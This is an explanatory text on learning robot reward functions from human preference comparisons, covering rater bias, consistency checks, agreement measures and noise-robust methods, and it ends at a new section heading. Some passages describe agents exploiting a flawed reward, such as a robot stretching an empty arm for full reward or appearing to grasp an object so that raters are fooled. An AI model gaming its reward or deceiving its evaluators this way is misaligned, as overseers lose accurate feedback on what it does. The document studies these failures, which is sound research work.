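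Suppose the rack for clean glasses always stands to the right of the table robot. In every clip that raters prefer, the glass is in the rack and the arm is stretched to the right. In every clip they reject, neither is true. These three reward functions predict the labels equally well:

| Reward for the glass in the rack | Reward for the arm on the right | Gap between the clips | Chance of the correct choice |
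|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 95% |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 95% |

Only the first function describes what the raters want. With the second, the robot can earn the full reward by stretching out an empty arm, and with the third it can earn half the reward without risking dropping a glass. More labels of the same kind won't distinguish the three functions, because all three predict those labels equally well.

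In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found that irrelevant features, errors in the stated preferences and missing information about the state can each make this problem worse. Training on the faulty reward tends to lead the agent into situations unlike those in the comparisons, where the predicted reward is high but the true reward is low.

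The engineers could fix this by showing raters clips in which one feature appears without the other. They could move the rack to the left, or include a clip in which the arm reaches to the right with nothing in its gripper. If people keep answering queries during training, the agent may produce such clips itself. Once it starts reaching with an empty gripper, raters can mark this down, and the second and third reward functions will no longer fit the ratings.

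Adding camera views doesn't solve this problem, and may worsen it if the reward model also receives them, because each view adds details that could accompany success by chance. Showing raters information that the reward model doesn't receive can also cause errors. Suppose raters see a force display and reject clips in which the gripper squeezes a glass too hard, but the reward model receives only the camera images. It can't learn to penalise force directly, so it can only fit the raters' choices to something visible, such as the speed of the arm. It may then give a low score to a fast, gentle robot and a high score to a slow one that crushes the glass.

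## How can unreliable answers be detected?

Asking more people to judge the same clips corrects some errors and reinforces others. Suppose three raters compare two clips of the table robot lifting a glass, one lift is better, and the majority decides the label. If the choice is close and each rater is independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 78% of the time. This is the probability that all three are right (0.7³ = 0.343) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441).

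Now suppose the gripper nearly crushes the glass in the faster clip, but the video doesn't show this. Most raters prefer the fast lift, so each rater chooses correctly only 40% of the time.

| Number of raters | Majority is right if each rater is right 70% of the time | Majority is right if each rater is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% |
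| 25 | 98% | 15% |

The mistakes in the 70% column are *random error*, which favours neither clip and averages out. Those in the 40% column include a *systematic bias* that pushes most raters towards the same wrong answer, so adding raters makes the wrong label more likely. A reward model behaves much like a majority vote even if only one rater judges each pair, because training finds the reward that best fits all the answers.

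### Seven tests

Engineers could reverse the majority's answer if they knew which pairs belonged in the 40% column. Several tests can help find these pairs, though each misses some kind of bias.

| Test | What it can reveal | What passes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Show the same pair again later | Slips, tiredness and unsettled opinions | A mistake the rater makes both times |
| Show it with the sides swapped | A habit of clicking left or right | A bias towards something in the clips, such as speed |
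| Reword the question | Answers that depend on the wording | A bias that affects both wordings |
| Include pairs with a known answer | Inattention and misunderstood instructions | Bias on harder pairs, and errors in the "known" answers |
| Compare raters with one another | Careless raters and differences of opinion | A bias that the raters share |
| Count the "can't tell" answers | Pairs that raters know they can't judge | Confident mistakes |
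| Compare with choices about real behaviour | Hypothetical bias | Anything people also overlook in real life |

### Repeats and swapped sides

Even a careful rater may often change her answer when she sees the same pair of clips twice. If she picks clip A with probability p each time, she gives the same answer twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a reward gap of 1 between the clips gives p = 0.73, so she would repeat her answer only 61% of the time. With a gap of 3, she would repeat it 91% of the time. Repeat rates are therefore comparable only between sets of pairs that are about equally hard.

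How often raters repeat their answers also depends on how long they have had to forget them. In Lyu and colleagues' study, raters of robot clips repeated 79% or 89% of their answers, but they saw the repeats within a single session of 90 to 120 minutes and may have remembered some pairs. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot answers again after three days and preferred the same one in 68% of 75 comparisons. This result may not hold for clips, but it is a reason to wait a few days before repeating a pair.

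Asking a rater the same question again, after any delay, will not reveal a mistake that the rater makes both times. According to *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's beliefs about an agent's abilities affect which behaviour they prefer. A rater who thinks the table robot will notice a glass hanging over the edge may approve of the glass's placement today and again next week.

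To measure the effect of swapping the sides, ordinary repeats are needed as a baseline, because some answers change even when the sides stay the same. In *Robots in the City* (2026), where AI models instead of people compared pictures of robots, two models made the same choice in 81% and 82% of ordinary repeats, and in 74% and 75% of repeats with the pictures swapped. Position therefore accounted for about seven percentage points of the inconsistency.

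If the program places the clips at random, it can detect a left-hand habit without repeating any queries, by counting how often a rater clicks left. The rater described earlier, who prefers the slow lift 70% of the time but clicks left without thinking on one query in five, clicks left on 60% of all queries, while someone with no habit would do so on about 50%. When queries are repeated, she makes the same choice 57% of the time with the sides unchanged and 53% with them swapped, a difference that would take thousands of repeats to measure well. The program should count each rater's clicks separately, since one person's left-hand habit can hide another's right-hand one.

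Testing whether wording changes a rater's answers requires two questions that mean the same thing. The delivery game's questions about outcomes and decision-making are unsuitable because a rater can sensibly answer them differently. Asking "which is better?" on one day and "which is worse?" on another is closer to a fair test. But if the rater imagines an empty kitchen both times, comparing her answers won't reveal that she forgot about the child.

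### Known answers, doubts and real choices

*Reward Lightning* (2026), which concerns generated videos and not agents, hid pairs with known answers among the others, at a rate of 5%, and discarded all the data from anyone who failed them. A person who judges 100 pairs sees five of these. Someone who clicks at random gets all five right only once in 32 times, so the test works well against raters who aren't watching.

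Requiring raters to get all five easy pairs right is harsher on ordinary raters than it looks. Christiano and colleagues assumed that everyone answers at random 10% of the time. A rater who does this gets 5% of easy pairs wrong, and so has a 23% chance of getting at least one of the five wrong.

Known-answer pairs are usually easy, because people would dispute the answers to harder ones. A rater who can tell a whole glass from a smashed one may still misjudge how tightly a robot is gripping it. Engineers could make the test harder by using recordings from a robot with a force sensor. If raters consistently approve of lifts that nearly broke the glass, the clips lack information the raters need.

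Raters sometimes know that they can't see enough to judge, and the interface should let them report it. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), which compares generated videos, gives annotators separate buttons for "Tie" and "Cannot Judge". Without the second button, a rater comparing two attempts to lift a glass may choose a tie because their view of the glass is blocked, and the reward model will learn that the two lifts are equally good.

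Like Christiano and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left "can't tell" answers out of training, but these answers are worth counting before they are discarded. If most of them come from one camera position, the engineers should move the camera. This check would have missed the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, because the raters thought they could tell what it was doing.

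Only comparing answers with real choices can detect hypothetical bias. This requires a sample of real outcomes, such as those used for calibration. People who try both lifting speeds at home for a week will find out how much waiting annoys them. They may not find out that the fast lift weakens their glasses if the glasses take a year to break.

### How much do raters of robot clips agree?

Two people who choose between clips by tossing coins agree half the time. *Kappa* (κ) is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

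κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The correction for chance matters when one answer is much more common than the other. If two people each label 90% of clips "success" at random, they agree 82% of the time, and their κ is 0.

In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three annotators each compared 200 pairs of robot videos from each of two simulated settings. They didn't know which policy had produced which video, and the order was random. They were unanimous on 78.5% of pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other. When the annotators split two to one, one of the three possible pairings of annotators still agreed, so two annotators agreed about 86% of the time on average, which gives a κ of about 0.7.

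That figure slightly overstates the annotators' reliability. In about a third of the pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed, which is usually easy to judge. If the annotators were unanimous on all of those, they were unanimous on only about 68% to 70% of the rest. The criteria also included how well the robot controlled its force, which a video barely shows, so annotators may sometimes have agreed only because they made the same guess.

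Annotators agree less often when they score on a scale than when they make choices, at least before training. The annotators for *RoboJudge* (2026) scored generated robot videos from 1 to 5 for how well the videos obeyed physics and followed instructions. In the first practice round, two annotators gave the same score 32.8% of the time. After four rounds of feedback, the figure was 52.9%, and 92.1% of scores were within one point of each other. The feedback taught everyone to apply the same definitions, which would have raised agreement just as much if the definitions had been poor.

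Researchers can also raise agreement by leaving out the hard cases. *UVE* (2025) reports a κ of 0.803 for comparisons of generated videos, but its annotators labelled only the pairs they felt confident about and discarded the rest. A reward model for the table robot would need to handle such uncertain pairs too.

To tell carelessness from real differences of opinion, researchers can compare how often raters agree with each other and with their own earlier answers. If everyone held the same opinion and made mistakes equally often, the two rates would be the same. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), four people scored scenes of a robot moving among people, and each scored 200 of them twice. On the first of two questions, they agreed almost perfectly with their own earlier scores but less well with each other. The gap probably reflects stable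 differences between them, though memory of their earlier scores may explain some of it.

Many projects use these measures to remove raters. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (2025) gave every rater the same 15 control questions and repeated five of the questions. It dropped 8 of 34 raters for very low consistency with themselves and ended with 22. The paper acknowledges that with so few repeats, small changes in a person's answers can greatly change their consistency score.

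Removing people who disagree with the group is riskier. For *RobotEQ-Video* (2026), annotators judged whether a robot's action would be appropriate in a social situation. The researchers rejected candidates whose agreement was below the group's average. Unless everyone ties, this rule rejects somebody even from an excellent group. The researchers then excluded actions on which the remaining annotators disagreed, which makes a clean benchmark but removes the situations in which people want different things from a robot. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) doesn't count differences between people as errors, and judges quality by whether each person gives stable answers when asked again.

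### Was there a preference to begin with?

Someone may contradict herself because she had no opinion until the question required one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide the answers that people give when they judge text for AI training into four categories:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference and responds only because the task requires it.
- A *constructed preference* is an opinion formed on the spot from whatever stands out, and may come out differently next time.
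- A *measurement artifact* results from a fault in the process, such as a rater who misunderstood the task.
- A *genuine preference* reflects what the person values, even if she hasn't fully made up her mind.

Four proposed tests check whether a rater's answers are consistent. *Temporal consistency* means giving the same answer to the same item at different times, *framing consistency* means giving the same answer when the item is worded differently, and *order consistency* means giving the same answer whichever option comes first. *Cross-item consistency* means taking a similar position on different items that involve the same value. For example, a rater who objects when the table robot's arm passes close to a child might be expected to object when it passes close to a sleeping adult.

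A rater can pass all four tests and still answer a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. If one rater always takes "better" to mean faster and another always takes it to mean gentler, both are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they read the criteria, or using statistical tests that compare how groups respond.

Asking people to reflect has had mixed results. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) found that annotators of robot videos were more accurate when they had to write down a reason. But people may come up with the reason after they choose. In *choice blindness*, people fail to notice that they have been handed an option they rejected, and they often defend it. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) concluded that raters can't detect how the context of a question shapes their feedback for language models.

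### What happened when inconsistent raters were removed

Ghafouri and colleagues tried their tests on two existing datasets of judgements about text. In the first, PRISM, people had scored chatbot replies out of 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had given identical replies scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave a chatbot's routine greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

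The researchers classed 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. These figures don't show how common each category is, because the researchers classified only inconsistent answers. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people had rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. The researchers picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. However, another pair was not quite equivalent, because one prompt asked what degrees a bank's executives usually hold and the other asked where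 its chief executive had studied.

Less consistent people also rated the prompts as less harmful. Removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6% of prompts.

The paper's abstract also reports that this filtering moved the average rating by over 13 points. But in the results section, 13.2 points is the difference between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the group. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

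Ghafouri and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that inconsistency isn't just random noise, but the rating scale could produce some of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random averages about 50, which pulls down the average for any prompt that careful readers would rate 85. Someone who gives everything 100 is perfectly consistent, even if they read none of the prompts. The researchers found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it. They leave open whether removing inconsistent people would improve the reward model.

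### What the same study would need with clips

We can't infer from these results that judgements of clips would have an 18.6% error rate. Some should be more consistent, because it is easier to tell whether a glass broke than whether a prompt is harmful. Others may be less reliable. Comparing two clips of an untrained robot twitching is perhaps most like judging the chatbot's greeting, since both offer little basis for a preference.

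A replication would need to show each person the same pairs again several days later, mixed in with new ones. It would need many repeats, because ten are too few to measure one person's consistency. If a person's true consistency is 80%, ten repeats could easily give a figure from 55% to 100%, while a hundred would usually give one between 72% and 88%.

The equivalent of a reworded prompt would be the same movement with an irrelevant detail changed. A simulator can replay one trajectory with a blue table instead of a brown one, and a rater's choice shouldn't depend on the colour. (A new camera angle would be a poor choice, because it might show her something she had missed.)

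The researchers should then train three reward models: one on all the answers, one without the inconsistent raters' answers, and one with the same number of raters removed at random. The third is needed because removing any raters from a small group changes the result of some close votes. The researchers could judge whether the filtering helped by comparing the behaviour of the agents trained with each model.

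### What counts as a mistake?

All these tests check for wrong answers, but what makes an answer right depends on why people were asked. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. Under *extension*, they stand in for the designers, who lack the time to judge every case. Under *evidence*, they provide information about something independent of the designers, which may be a fact or what a community thinks. Under *authority*, their decision counts because of who they are, much as a jury's does.

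Coyne writes about language models, but the distinction applies easily to the table robot.

| Role of the label | Example question | What makes an answer wrong | Is disagreement a warning sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does this lift follow the company's handling rules? | The designers would have answered differently | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Did the glass touch the rack? | It conflicts with what happened | Yes |
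| Evidence about a community | Would diners find the arm too close? | It misrepresents what diners think | Not necessarily |
| Authority | How close may the robot come to the residents of this care home? | The residents were not fairly represented, or the answer doesn't express the rater's decision | Not necessarily |

When raters are asked to apply the designers' own judgement to more clips, the designers can test them with pairs whose correct answers the designers have already chosen. If the designers disagree with a rater, they can overrule her. Using the same test on care-home residents, who are asked for their own preferences, would remove anyone who disagreed with the company, which defeats the purpose of asking them. Showing residents the same pair twice is fairer, because it checks only whether each resident gives a stable answer.

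Authority also requires a random or representative group, and designers who agree to be bound by its decisions. In Coyne's view, being hired does not give a lone annotator this authority. Researchers who label their own clips of a backflip are therefore extending their own judgement, which is fine, but they wouldn't have the authority to decide how near a robot should come to other people's faces.

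Coyne recommends splitting a judgement into parts and choosing a role for each, instead of using one procedure for all of them. The question "Which clip is better?" combines a fact about the glass, a company rule about speed and a resident's comfort. If these were asked about separately, the engineers could check the fact about the glass against a sensor and let the residents judge comfort.

In *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) treat collecting preferences as survey research, in which the designer has to define the population, show that the question measures what it is meant to measure, and justify how the answers are combined. They find that current practice for chatbots falls short on all three. They also compare collecting preferences to content moderation, because whoever chooses and instructs the raters decides what the system may do.

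Studies of video clips often leave out who the raters were and what instructions they were given. A report that "raters preferred policy A" can mean that three students preferred it after reading a page of instructions. Their judgements may be good evidence about whether a drawer opened, but they are weak evidence about what kitchen owners want.

### Judging the trained agent

Labels can pass every test and still lead to an agent that behaves badly, so the last check is to train an agent on the reward model and have people judge its behaviour. Testing the reward model on held-out labels can't replace this check, because those labels share any bias in the rest, and training also leads the agent to behaviour that no label covered.

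If researchers already know the true reward, they can calculate the result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues put each trained policy on a scale where 0 is the average score of random moves and 1 is the best possible score:

(policy's score − random score) / (best score − random score)

If random driving scores −30, perfect driving 45 and the trained van 40, the result is 70 / 75 = 0.93. Anything above 0.9 counted as near-optimal.

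Real tasks have no such score, so people have to compare the agent with another one. In *RobotArena ∞*, evaluators make double-blind comparisons of two policies attempting the same task from the same starting position in the same simulated scene. They choose the better policy or a tie and explain why. For the table robot, the other agent could be one trained on a hand-written reward, or one trained without the suspect labels. A hundred comparisons give only a rough answer, since if evaluators prefer one agent 60% of the time, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

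The judges should be people who did not rate the clips, and they should see more than the raters did. Otherwise, a robot that only appears to grasp an object will fool them too. They should also watch whole attempts, because a robot can do well in every two-second clip without ever finishing a task such as clearing a table.

If an agent behaves badly, engineers can use its reward model to help find out why. Suppose a robot keeps setting glasses down on the edge of the table. If the reward model gives this a low score, it has learned the right preference from the labels, and reinforcement learning has failed to find better behaviour. If the score is high, the engineers can show clips of the behaviour to the original raters. If the raters dislike it, the reward model has extrapolated badly, and labels on these clips should help. If they approve, the problem is the clips, the question or the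 choice of raters, and collecting more answers in the same way would only reinforce the error.

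## How can a reward model allow for biased answers?

Engineers who find unreliable answers in their data can change how the reward model learns from them instead of throwing them away. Every way of doing this assumes something about how raters go wrong. The most common assumption is that raters make random mistakes, and make fewer of them when the difference between two clips is large.

### One number for reliability

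With one extra number, the Bradley-Terry rule can represent both careful and careless raters. The number is β, the *rationality parameter*, and it multiplies each clip's total reward:

P(A) = exp(β R(A)) / [exp(β R(A)) + exp(β R(B))]

A rater with β = 0 chooses at random. The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the clip with the higher total reward. The usual rule sets β = 1. Suppose again that a slow lift has a total reward of 2 and a fast lift has 1.

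| β | Chance that she picks the slow lift | Loss if she picks the fast lift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 2.13 |

The choice of β hardly matters for a single rater who only compares clips. Doubling β and halving every reward gives the same probabilities, and the halved rewards favour the same behaviour.

Assuming the same β for every rater can bias the learned reward when some raters are more careful than others. Suppose a broken plate and a long delay are equally bad, each creating a reward gap of 1. A careless rater (β = 0.5) judges the clips with broken plates and picks the better clip 62% of the time. A careful rater (β = 2) judges the clips with delays and picks the better clip 88% of the time. An algorithm that assumes β = 1 for both will infer a gap of 0.5 for the plate and 2 for the delay, so the robot learns that delays are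 four times as bad as breakages. With the right β for each rater, the algorithm infers a gap of 1 in both cases. The same problem arises when one person answers in two formats and finds one of them harder.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* estimates β by calibration. The researchers tell a person which reward function to apply, collect 20 answers, and choose the β that makes those answers most likely. They tested this with simulated people on a grid of coloured tiles, where each colour had its own reward. The simulated people had biases that the formula doesn't describe. Some were short-sighted, some paid attention only to the most intense moments, and some were too optimistic about what would happen next.

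Fitting β helped with short-sightedness and the focus on intense moments. When simulated people with both biases demonstrated the task, an agent that assumed β = 1 lost 37% of the possible improvement over random moves. It lost 11% with a fitted β and 5% with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with optimism. That bias should matter less for clips, because a rater can see what happened, though she may still be too hopeful about what happens after the clip ends.

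If engineers have to guess β, they should guess low. When a person makes no mistakes, her true reward function fits her answers as well as any other, whatever β the algorithm assumes. But if she makes a mistake, the likelihood of her true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

The researchers also tested the method with seven people. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, because people compared the routes almost perfectly. Routes over coloured tiles are much easier to judge than most clips of robots, so this doesn't show whether fitting β is worthwhile for clips.

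### Raters who are consistently wrong

A rater who misreads the buttons and always picks the worse clip is very informative if the algorithm reverses her answers. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this by letting each rater's β become negative. At β = −1, a rater picks the slow lift only 27% of the time, so her vote for the fast lift counts as evidence for the slow one. The method learns each rater's β along with the reward, without calibration and without requiring raters to judge the same pairs.

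The answers alone can't determine which raters to reverse. If the algorithm changes the sign of every reward and every β, all the probabilities stay the same, but the robot learns to do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues therefore assume that most raters are reliable. All raters have equal influence at the start, so the reward first moves in the direction the majority favours, and the values of β separate only afterwards. In artificial tests with a reliable majority, this gave the right direction about 99% of the time. On four simulated control tasks, the method also trained better agents than PEBBLE did.

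The assumption fails when most raters make the same mistake. If most of them overlook how hard the gripper squeezes a glass, the method will treat their answers as reliable and may reverse the answers of the few who noticed. The method could also misrepresent people with unusual tastes. If one care-home resident likes the robot to come close and everyone else wants it to stay away, the method may count her answers as preferences for distance too.

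### Filtering suspect labels

Other methods identify bad labels instead of bad raters. Neural networks usually learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so a label that the network still fits badly after some training is more likely to be wrong.

*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) sorts labels by their loss. If the reward model gives the rater's choice a probability of 90%, the loss is about 0.1 and RIME keeps the label. If the probability is below 0.1%, the loss is above 6.9 and RIME reverses the label. Between these extremes, it ignores labels whose loss exceeds a threshold that it keeps adjusting. The threshold is high at first, because a high loss may only mean that the agent has started to do something new.

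A program supplied the labels in the main tests, with up to 30% of them deliberately wrong. On a simulated button-pressing task with 10,000 labels, RIME succeeded in 99.9% of attempts when 10% of the labels were wrong, 92% when 20% were wrong, and 39% when 30% were wrong. With 20,000 labels and 30% of them wrong, RIME succeeded in 80% of attempts and PEBBLE in 22%. Filtering therefore helps a great deal, but a high error rate still increases the number of labels needed, and few projects could ask people for 20,000 comparisons for such a simple task.

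A reward model that selects its own training data may keep reinforcing its errors. Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *TREND*, try to prevent this with three reward models. Each model picks the 60% of labels in a batch that fit it best and passes them to the next model, which learns from them. The robot also starts with one to three expert demonstrations. In tests with 20% to 40% of the labels reversed, the method achieved success rates of up to 90%, even at 40%. The demonstrations, which contain no wrong labels, partly explain this result.

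All these filters treat disagreement with the learned pattern as a sign of error. This is reasonable when a rater presses the wrong button by accident. But suppose most raters are fooled by a robot hand that only appears to grasp an object, and a few notice the gap. The correct labels would then fit the learned pattern badly, so the filter would discard or reverse them. The three models in TREND would probably all make this mistake, since they learn from the same raters.

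### Asking questions people can answer

Engineers can also prevent some errors by choosing better pairs. A program that looks for the pairs it is least sure about will often find pairs that the rater can't judge either. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, therefore choose questions by how much information the answer should provide:

information gained = uncertainty about the answer − uncertainty that would remain if the reward function were known

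The second term is the rater's own uncertainty. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. For a pair of near-identical clips, both predict that the rater will choose at random. For another pair, one predicts clip A with 95% probability and the other predicts clip B with 95% probability. For both pairs, the program's overall prediction is 50:50, which is one bit of uncertainty. The rater's own uncertainty about the near-identical clips is also one bit, so the program would learn nothing from the answer. For the other pair it is 0.29 bits, so the program would gain 0.71 bits. In simulations and a user study, Bıyık and colleagues found that choosing pairs by how much information they would provide led to easier questions and faster learning.

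*CLARIFY* (2025) applies a similar idea to deep reward models. It learns a representation in which segments that people can easily tell apart lie far from each other, and uses these distances to choose pairs. A simulated rater could tell the two segments apart in 47% to 76% of its pairs, depending on the task, which was more than for competing methods. In a small test, people also skipped fewer of its pairs.

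Pairs of clips that are hard to judge can be more useful than clear ones. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) found that choosing pairs by the reward model's uncertainty produced more ties than other methods but trained a better four-legged robot. A clear pair may also be misleading, because a faked grasp looks clearly better than a failed one.

### Raters made of code

*B-Pref* is best known for its simulated raters. Each one knows the true reward and departs from it in a fixed way.

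| Simulated rater | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with the higher total reward |
| Random | Follows the Bradley-Terry rule with β = 1 |
| Mistaken | Picks the worse clip 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both totals are too low |
| Indifferent | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Gives earlier moments less weight, so a reward ten steps before the end counts 35% as much as one at the end |

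Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the 2017 method with these raters. Both methods generally performed well despite ties and skipped questions. On the four-legged robot, a rater that could skip or call a tie was even more useful than a perfect one that had to choose every time. The mistaken and random raters, which give wrong labels, often made performance much worse.

The mistaken rater is as likely to err on an obvious pair as on a difficult one. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) argue that people's errors depend on what is in the clips. A person may confuse two similar clips or miss a small detail, such as a barely visible football. The researchers simulated several such error patterns, with 10% to 40% of labels wrong, and used RIME to learn from the labels.

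Wrong labels were often most harmful on pairs where the reward model's prediction was uncertain. With 30% of labels wrong, a simulated running robot scored 473 when the errors were random but 182 when they fell on uncertain pairs. With 40% wrong, the scores were 309 and 2. The reason may be that RIME's filter can't distinguish a correct label from a wrong one when the reward model predicts 50:50, because both then have a loss of 0.69. In 94% of the comparisons on this robot, RIME was not the best method, even though some of the others did not try to remove wrong labels.

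Errors on clips with similar movements could be less harmful than random ones. With 40% of labels wrong, a simulated walker scored 360 when the errors fell on similar clips and 120 when they were random, probably because similar clips earn similar rewards, so confusing them does little harm. The pattern didn't hold for every robot. Li and colleagues also had a small AI model compare images from a pole-balancing task. It got 46% of the answers wrong, mostly on nearly identical images, but the agent still learned. When a program reversed the same share of labels at random, the agent failed completely. An error rate is therefore of little use without knowing which pairs the errors affect.

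These more elaborate simulated raters are still guesses about how people give feedback. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, point out that *B-Pref* draws on neither human data nor research on cognitive biases. They argue that people's feedback varies with the person and the setting and changes over time. A simulated rater's standard for a good walk stays the same after fifty clips, and the rater judges each clip only by the rewards within it. Success with such raters shows only that an algorithm can handle the errors the raters' designers thought of.

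### When the raters are people

Cheng and colleagues tested RIME with people as well as programs. Five students who knew nothing about robotics compared clips of Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. The researchers told them only that the goal was a backflip. Nearly 40% of their answers did not match a reward function that experts had written for the task, more than the highest error rate in the simulated tests. Even so, RIME learned from 100 answers to do several backflips in a row, and did much better than PEBBLE.

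The students' disagreements with the experts' formula were probably not random errors, because random errors would make this result very surprising. When 40% of answers are reversed at random, 100 answers contain no more information than three error-free ones. Some disagreements may have concerned pairs with almost equal scores, where a wrong answer does little harm. Others may have been sensible opinions about backflips that the formula didn't reflect.

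The success is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the simulations. RIME worked at an error rate where random errors would have left it almost nothing to learn from, so the simulated raters were a poor model of these students. With only five students and one task, it is hard to say whether other people's errors would be as harmless.

Other human labels look even worse by this measure. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that people's answers contradicted the task's reward in 60% of cases in one dataset of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and 55% in another. The paper calls this noise and attributes its method's limited success on these tasks to it. But random answers would contradict the reward only 50% of the time. Unless the excess is due to chance, the raters either cared about something the reward doesn't measure or couldn't see something it does, and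 filtering out random errors would fix neither problem.

### The options a person had in mind

An algorithm can also misread a correct choice if it is wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. She doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

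The *choice set* is the set of options a person chooses from. In the usual formula, the probability of a choice c is

P(c) = exp(β R(c)) / sum of exp(β R(c′)) over every option c′ in the choice set

If the algorithm wrongly assumes that a person considered an attractive option, her actual choice looks like a rejection of it. Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across a grid that contained lava. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of these crossed some lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. It inferred a badly wrong reward function and acted on it.

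Some of these mistakes are harmless. When the person would have made the same choice from either set, the effects of assuming too many options and too few cancelled out on average. The worst results came when the person couldn't choose the best option, the robot thought she could, and the robot also left out some options she did have. In extreme cases the robot learned the opposite of what she wanted.

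A comparison between two clips can also have this problem. The program has an exact record of what it showed, but a rater may not notice everything in a clip. Suppose the table robot wipes up a spill at the edge of the picture in clip B, and the rater, who is watching the glass, picks clip A. The algorithm treats her choice as if she had seen the wiping, so it may infer that she dislikes it, as with the peanuts.

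Ratings and reward sketches are more prone to bias, because nobody records what the rater compared the clip with. This may be one reason people use rating scales differently. Showing every rater the same few reference clips first would give them a common standard.

### Values or mistakes?

Suppose a rater picks the fast lift 88% of the time. All the explanations in this table predict her answers equally well.

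| Explanation | True reward gap in favour of the fast lift | How she answers |
|---|---|---|
| She likes fast lifts | 2 | Fairly reliably (β = 1) |
| She likes fast lifts very much | 4 | Carelessly (β = 0.5) |
| She dislikes fast lifts | −2 | With the buttons mixed up (β = −1) |
| She dislikes strain on the glass | −2 | As if the gap were 2, because she can't see the strain |

The robot should lift quickly if either of the first two explanations is true, and slowly if either of the others is. Asking more people the same question won't help.

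Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable account of how the person turns values into actions. They also showed that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out perverse accounts, because "she wants the opposite and always gets it wrong" is about as simple as "she wants this and gets it right". Telling a person's values from their mistakes therefore requires something besides their behaviour.

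Each method in this section makes such an assumption. A positive β means people are right more often than wrong, signed trust requires a reliable majority, and filtering assumes that correct labels form the main pattern. Even a plausible assumption may not be enough to identify the reward function. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that, in one test with extremely short-sighted simulated people, every candidate reward function explained their behaviour about equally well.

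Rohin Shah and colleagues replied in 2019 that weak assumptions might still be enough. They trained a neural network to imitate how a simulated person plans, biases included, and tried two ways of identifying the biases. One assumed that the person is close to rational. The other included tasks with known rewards, so that departures from the best behaviour revealed the biases. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. However, the network was only an approximate planner, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Lindner and El-Assady describe the results as mixed.

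Tasks with known rewards are fairly easy to create for clips. Researchers did this in the delivery game by telling people what coins and sheep were worth. They could measure how a rater's answers differ from the reward she was taught, then correct her other answers accordingly. This assumes that she makes the same mistakes about her own glasses as about points in a game, which nobody seems to have checked.

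Some of the explanations in the table are easier to test. If the rater switches to the slow lift after seeing the force on the glass, she probably disliked the strain all along. If she prefers a smashed glass to a whole one, she has probably mixed up the buttons. That test also relies on an assumption about values, but few people would dispute that a whole glass is better.

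## Can models judge clips in place of people?

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and produces text. Engineers can show it two clips, ask which one better meets a stated goal, and store the answer as they would a human rater's. Labels made this way are good enough to train simulated robots on simple tasks. But on harder tasks, the models often miss spills, knocks and shortcuts that people mark down.

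### Asking a model which clip is better

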